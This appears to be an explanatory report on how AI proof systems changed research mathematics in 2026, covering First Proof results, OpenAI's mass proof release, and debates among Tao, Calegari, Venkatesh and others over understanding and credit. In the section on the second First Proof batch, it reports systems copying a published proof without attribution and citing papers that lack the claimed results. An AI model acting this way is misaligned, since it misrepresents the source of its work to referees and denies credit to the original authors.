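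Tao has been cautious about these successes. The Rényi Institute's *Terence Tao on the Enduring Relevance of Erdős Problems* (2026) reports that he called the problems AI had solved by February 2026 "easier" ones. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that summer's International Congress, Tao complained that people announce successes and not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made or how much human help the system had. One of the few published failure rates comes from Google DeepMind's own sweep of the Erdős problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that only 13 (6.5%) of the 200 candidate solutions that graders marked right or wrong were "meaningfully correct".

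### Ten new problems at a time

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, was designed to avoid this bias. It collects research problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so a model cannot look up the answers. The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. OpenAI attempted all ten problems and judged in its *First Proof submissions* that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. It had also believed its proof of problem 2, but changed its mind after other mathematicians examined the proof.

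In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves. They gave four systems 24 hours to answer ten problems with no human help. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt. Academic teams built the other three, which were programs that call such models repeatedly and check the answers. Tao was a principal investigator on the UCLA team. Thirty experts graded the anonymous answers much as they would referee a journal submission, and an answer passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

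Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil, developed mainly at ETH Zürich, was the most successful of the four systems, with passing answers to six problems. The table gives the cost of each attempt in dollars.

| Problem | ProofCouncil passed? | ProofCouncil | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | Momus (Princeton) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Computability theory | Yes | 49 | 189 | 13 | 142 |
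| 2. Discrete geometry | Yes | 86 | 562 | 12 | 85 |
| 3. Discrete probability | Yes | 712 | 637 | 16 | 80 |
| 4. Metric geometry | No | 951 | 208 | 10 | 79 |
| 5. Stochastic differential equations | Yes | 313 | 642 | 11 | 61 |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | – | 218 | 11 | 72 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Yes | 44 | 480 | 13 | 115 |
| 8. Matroids | No | 321 | 757 | 14 | 198 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Yes | 36 | 516 | 8 | 81 |
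| 10. Von Neumann algebras | No | 673 | 589 | 8 | 100 |

Spending more helped, but no system made substantial progress on problem 4. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports an average cost of about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems that both systems answered. The organisers had dropped any candidate problem that had a quick solution in the literature, and the models they used for preliminary tests could not solve any of the ten, so the batch was harder than a random sample of research questions.

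Two of the problems help show whether AI can supply knowledge from other subfields. Problem 5 took its three contributors four or five weeks and required "the right mix of people", because some had the idea for the proof and others knew how to establish the necessary estimates. One system found a different proof that impressed the referees. In problem 3, the contributors' main step was to notice a connection with an old conjecture about sums of subsets. ProofCouncil passed with correct and partly new results, but it missed that connection, which would have let it prove more.

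The answers credited earlier work poorly. For problem 2, Richard Schwartz had adapted his own theorem about paper Möbius bands so that nobody could quote it directly. Three systems solved the problem by translating his published proof, and two of them did not cite it, though one copied parts of it almost line by line. A referee, evidently Schwartz, called the omission "pretty shocking". More generally, the answers often covered routine steps in great detail but skipped the hard ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result.

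The systems were much better by October. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems for a total of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, less than $4 per problem. At least one system correctly answered each problem in this third batch. The scoring now penalised wrong answers, and Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Citations remained weak, and the referees considered them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

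Anyone who could pay for the computing could have obtained these proofs without knowing any of the ten subjects, but it took about thirty specialists to determine which were correct.

### A counterexample and a mass release

Some results are much easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps whose coordinates are polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes this map. The Jacobian, a determinant built from a map's derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point, and for this map it always equals 1. Keller conjectured that whenever the Jacobian is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the first.

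In July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three dimensions. It is therefore false in every higher dimension too, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. A computer can check a counterexample almost instantly by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points map to the same point. Finding one is much harder. Three polynomials of degree six in three variables have 252 coefficients in total, and even allowing only −1, 0 and 1 for each gives about 10¹²⁰ combinations. Tao noted in his blog post "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" how quickly anyone could verify the example and how unlikely a brute-force search was to find it. He wrote the post to help mathematicians understand the result, whose correctness was no longer in doubt.

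In August, OpenAI released ten results that Bloom called "big news", as SiliconANGLE reported, and on 6 October it published hundreds of papers on 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) called 2026 perhaps the most dramatic year in mathematics since Euclid. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the October release in *On mass-produced math*, four days after it appeared. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of those attempted, and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most of the results are general proofs, and 78 are counterexamples. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost that Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

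About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics, but they were more critical of how little OpenAI disclosed. It published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and its "reasoning traces" for those ten were compressed summaries of the model's attempts. For most of the release, readers therefore cannot tell how much mathematical guidance the prompts contained.

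Correct proofs can still have problems with writing and attribution. In August, Tao had observed that AI-written proofs often spend too long on trivial points, pass quickly over the interesting ones and fail to place the result in the literature. These faults matter more with hundreds of papers than with one, because a specialist has to work out what is new in each. Tao reported that Bloom's website already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check them, and in several cases the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to check them.

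### What the users already knew

The AlphaEvolve paper is the main evidence that AI helps experts work faster. It covers 67 problems, reports failures, and led to two further papers by Tao. However, he and his coauthors estimated the time saved and did not measure it against a control group.

There is less evidence that AI lets experts work in other subfields. The cases described here include only two partial examples, problem 1026 and the elliptic curves in the Kakeya proof. A person made the connection in problem 1026. Deep Think made the connection to elliptic curves, but the mathematicians knew enough to check the proof themselves. No professional in either case used AI to settle a question in a subfield they had not mastered.

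Barreto, Price and Grayzel obtained solutions without advanced training, though Barreto was studying mathematics at university. Price is the clearest example of an amateur, since he did not know what the problem was about. He also depended most on others, who recognised that the proof mattered and then made it readable. AI let people find a proof without knowing the subject, but someone who knew it still had to explain why the proof worked.

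These counts are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Barreto and Price began by giving ChatGPT open problems chosen at random, and nobody has counted how many other people did the same and got nothing useful.

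## Do mathematicians agree that AI lets people work outside their speciality?

They do not, but what they disagree about has changed. Until early 2026, a mathematician could reasonably doubt that AI would be much help with a hard problem in any subfield. By that autumn, even mathematicians who wanted nothing to do with AI accepted that it could prove major theorems. Mathematicians now dispute whether someone who gets a proof from AI in a subfield they don't know has really worked in that subfield.

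### A chance to become broader

Frank Calegari's *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026) makes the most direct case that AI can widen careers. Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, has often met mathematicians who cannot explain to someone slightly outside their field why their work is interesting. He blames a profession that steers people towards narrow technical skill, and he hopes AI will stop mathematicians from getting stuck on the first natural conjecture they cannot prove. His example is Apéry's proof that ζ(3), the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …), is irrational. The result interests Calegari much less than the proof, which has inspired him for over thirty years because it hints at an unexplained link between certain functions and arithmetic.

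At Melbourne University, Calegari learned from the topologists around him about hyperbolic three-manifolds, curved spaces that are closely connected to number theory. He says this helped his career immeasurably, but that it is still hard to be an expert in both topology and number theory, let alone pursue a crazy idea that combines them. An AI system could plausibly help him a great deal with this because he already knows enough of both subjects to ask a sensible question, while someone who knows only one would start from a worse position.

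Jeremy Avigad, who teaches mathematics and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, is optimistic for a different reason. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), he complained that the success of theorem-proving systems obscures a broader vision of what AI can do for mathematics. A month later, in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), he urged colleagues to solve harder problems and "think bigger thoughts". Avigad discusses a lecture that Bernhard Riemann had to give to qualify as a teacher. In 1853 Riemann offered Gauss three topics, and Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann was least prepared for. The lecture transformed geometry, and its ideas were later key to Einstein's general relativity. Avigad argues that no training scheme that rewards a model for successful attempts could have scored Riemann's choices, because the benefits were diffuse and took decades to appear.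 Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, also wants mathematicians to decide what is worth doing, and thinks that asking what will happen to mathematics turns them into spectators.

This hope depends partly on AI having few deep ideas of its own. Avigad wrote on 5 October that the AI solutions seen so far had combined available techniques. After OpenAI's mass release the next day, Calegari found the papers "atrociously written" but also saw "some tremendous ideas" in them. The computer scientist Amit Sahai had already written, in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), that the systems he worked with were producing beautiful new ideas. He expects every mathematician to experience being unable to keep up, which would give specialists and newcomers more in common, but not in the way Calegari hopes.

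First-hand reports are more modest. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi, an associate professor at Université Paris Cité, describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, find references and counterexamples, and attempt proofs. He has finally returned to ideas he had spent years noting down for later. When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not take their agreement to mean the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent.

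Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports using AI to prove and formalize new theorems and to summarise recent developments. He calls it a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career". That qualification is important because he and Idrissi both learned to judge arguments before they could use AI to produce them. Their experience suggests that AI can help professionals learn new material faster, but it is weak evidence about students, who have yet to develop that judgement.

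### Too unreliable to help?

Sceptics had good grounds for a long time. Tao found GPT-4 fluent but often wrong in 2023, and o1 short of ideas in 2024. In August 2025, Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan summed up three years of experiments with LLMs such as ChatGPT in *Large Language Models in Math* (2025). By then they could solve most algebraic geometry homework problems, but in research they helped him with tasks like writing code to test examples, searching for papers and typesetting. In the August 2026 version, he reported using them fairly frequently for a variety of things. He also warned that their usefulness varies greatly, since people work in different ways on different types of problem.

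Early in 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto examined AI answers to the first batch of First Proof problems. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, quotes him as saying the solutions sat among "an enormous amount of garbage". That March, Tao and Tanya Klowden, who studies art, published *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). They wrote that models could still make mistakes such as claiming that all odd numbers are prime, and that a completely autonomous AI could not yet settle deep conjectures.

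Six months later this was out of date. In September OpenAI announced that a model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by December Braverman was listing the generalized Riemann hypothesis among recent AI proofs. Litt's view had changed too. His September essay, *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), assumes that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics.

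Two days after OpenAI's October release, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, wrote that he had expected to find a few of his favourite open problems in it. Instead, it contained claimed proofs of every major problem he had ever mentioned in public. He had not expected this "all at once" or "with such nonchalance."

Calegari quotes this lament and answers it with a precedent, the classification of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify them in 1972 and declared it finished in 1983, although one case took another two decades. Many mathematicians then lost interest in the area, even though it still had rich questions. Calegari thinks the profession can avoid repeating this if it hires people who rework the new proofs and keep asking questions after the famous problem is solved.

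A correct proof may still be of little use to someone outside the subfield. On Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, Emily Riehl described an argument for throwing away any prose proof that humans can't understand and asking the AI for a formal one. A non-specialist could then rely on Lean to check the logic. But Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its senior authors, point out that a checked proof may still contribute nothing new. It may also be unreadable. Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, observes that Lean proofs of the hardest theorems run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and that the machine's translation into ordinary language seems to get messier and less faithful as proofs get longer. Maggi also credits LLMs with finding connections between distant parts of the literature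 on a scale no individual can match, so they can lead someone to a new subfield where that person can't read the proofs they find.

### An answer is not yet understanding

The Navier–Stokes result intensified the argument about understanding and started a dispute over credit. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Euler equations are the version without viscosity. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, recalls that he and Levent Alpöge released their result on the Euler equations on the night of 7 September 2026. It established blow-up in three dimensions when an outside force acts on the fluid. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, reports that Buckmaster also made serious allegations of misconduct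 by OpenAI. The next day OpenAI announced that its internal model had proved blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, again with an outside force, and people began to debate how much credit belonged to humans and how much to the machine. The allegations are Buckmaster's account and are separate from whether the proof is correct.

OpenAI supplied both a Lean proof and a written argument, but many mathematicians were still dissatisfied. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede explain why in *After Math* (2026). A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, while an intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof without producing an intelligible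 one.

Henry Cohn's *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) borrows a programmers' term for shortcuts that cause extra work later. Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, finds many AI solutions cryptic, messy and needlessly complicated. He says people's first drafts can be just as bad, but authors try hard to improve them. A proof that others can build on makes a subfield easier to enter, and Cohn contrasts two human examples. Even if Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is valid, it has had little of the hoped-for impact because the wider community has not been able to understand it. Maryna Viazovska, however, solved a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, and her solution opened up many lines of research that he could join.

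Better AI will probably fix the bad writing. It will help less with the other problem Cohn raised, that nobody can understand mathematics deeply by passively absorbing it. Readers have to question an argument and rebuild it for themselves, however clearly someone explains it. In his July congress lecture, Tao added that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

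Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, goes further in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*. He argues that mathematicians invent concepts to make big arguments manageable for human minds, and that machines may remove the need for those concepts. He compares how he and DeepMind's AlphaProof approached an Olympiad problem, which asks for all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all sufficiently large n. Venkatesh worked modulo one prime at a time, as number theorists usually do, because division then works much as it does in school algebra. AlphaProof worked directly modulo ab + 1, which is usually not prime.

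The rest of the proof is short once someone has thought of ab + 1. Modulo ab + 1, the product ab equals −1, so the inverse of a is −b. There are arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ equals that inverse, and for those n, ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b and, by symmetry, bⁿ + a. The greatest common divisor of these two numbers eventually stops changing, so ab + 1 must also divide both of them for large n where aⁿ and bⁿ equal 1 modulo ab + 1. It therefore divides b + 1 and a + 1, which is possible only if a = b = 1. The proof is easy to follow, but Venkatesh cannot say why AlphaProof tried ab + 1.

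One such trick does no harm, but Venkatesh worries about what happens when machines do this kind of work routinely. He once built an elaborate theory just to determine whether a number was positive or negative, and he would not have bothered if a machine could have done it. He thinks mathematical language may change so completely that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could barely understand each other. This matters for the burden of knowledge because good concepts help make a subject easier to learn. If mathematicians stop inventing them, newcomers will have to absorb more or take more on trust. Venkatesh does not treat this as inevitable. People will still need concepts to talk to each other, and perhaps to machines, and algebraists rewrote their language several times in the twentieth century without destroying the subject.

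On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual insight. The signatories, who include Tao, Scholze and Duminil-Copin, object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks and announcing solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. They also defend the slow process by which students develop their skills on suitable problems. By late September, about 8,000 people had signed the declaration.

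András Juhász of Oxford gives the best reply to the more nostalgic forms of this argument. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he writes that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore the subject, and should not keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. The medallists do not ask for problems to be kept unsolved, and they accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding. Litt also believes that human understanding can deepen even as producing mathematics depends on it less. But he agrees with many critics that understanding will plausibly stall if universities fail to adapt.

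Tao said in 2024 that a new type of mathematician would take ugly machine proofs and make sense of them. Klowden and Tao extended the idea in March 2026, suggesting that some mathematicians might specialise in proving results with AI while others use the latest literature to propose new directions. Max Weinreich, who argues in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) for total opposition to AI in mathematics, doubts that anyone will want to digest the output. He says that checking a flood of AI papers sounds boring and that people understand best what they have written up themselves. He also points out that Tao, in his own "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample, reported explanations he had obtained from AI.

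Experience so far supports both of them. Lichtman and Tao shortened and clarified the proof that Liam Price got from ChatGPT, but many AI proofs on Bloom's site still have no expert to vouch for them. Cohn suggests this is partly because the community gives less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it. Tao's answer therefore works for results that experts already care about, but much less well for others.

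### What Tao changed and what he kept

In March 2026 Klowden and Tao still treated AI as a tool or junior partner. They considered it fairly safe for finding faults in human work, but unsafe for creating anything that people or proof assistants could not check. They also worried about "odorless" proofs, which look well written and may pass a formal check but give little insight. Readers of such proofs lose the clues they normally use to judge an argument before checking it, as they did with GPT-4's fluent prose in 2023.

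By July Tao was mainly concerned about the quantity of proofs. In his congress lecture, he divided problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into standard theory. AI has sped up the first two, so he expected proofs to pile up faster than mathematicians could explain and absorb them. He cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Solving open problems was a fair measure of progress when it also produced techniques, trained students and led to textbooks, but a machine can now solve them without doing any of these. He wanted the profession to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and the slow work of turning results into standard theory.

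In October, Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech that he had planned more than a year earlier as a talk on machine-assisted proof, but had changed significantly because of recent events (*Math 2.0* post, 2026). His *Math 2.0* slides (2026) state that users increasingly need no special expertise to obtain solutions to open problems, and that further blind optimisation of problem-solving is "actively harmful". He also noted that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing.

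Tao grew more worried about how people were using AI as he became more convinced of what it could do. Two opposing descriptions of him each leave out part of this change. Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings*, contrasts Tao's optimism in 2024 with his recent alarm, while Weinreich reports that some people call him an "evangelist for AI".

Tao's most concrete proposal is that authors should not publish a result unless they have shown that they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to sources. A proof that no human can explain would count as incomplete, even if Lean has accepted it.

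Under this rule, Price would have had to learn the subject or find a coauthor who knew it before publishing his proof. A professional from another subfield could get the proof first and then learn enough to explain it, without mastering the whole subfield. But they would need to know much more than the proof itself to credit the right sources and answer experts' questions.

The rule is harder to apply to large teams. If every author must be able to give the talk, the rule would exclude many contributors to projects like PFR, whom Tao praised because they could help while understanding only a piece of the proof. If one author is enough, the others can still know only their own part. Experts who already have too many proofs to read would also have to judge the talks.

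Other mathematicians have proposed similar tests. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT call for universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire and train people. Weinreich, who rejects most of Tao's programme, would let anyone become a co-owner of a result, even after publication, by showing that they understand it as well as an author does. This would be more generous to outsiders than Tao's rule, since they could earn credit by learning someone else's proof. It would also be slow, because explaining a full paper to a sceptical audience can take a whole graduate course.

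Tao has changed his mind about how mathematics should be done as well as about what AI can do. In 2024 he wanted mathematics to work more like a factory, and it didn't trouble him that nobody might understand the whole of a large proof. He now thinks that producing proofs faster can damage the subject and that somebody must be able to explain each one. He still believes in proof assistants, large collaborations and a separate profession of making sense of machine proofs. He also still uses AI, including for the literature search and diagrams in his congress essay and to maintain a public summary of his views on the technology.
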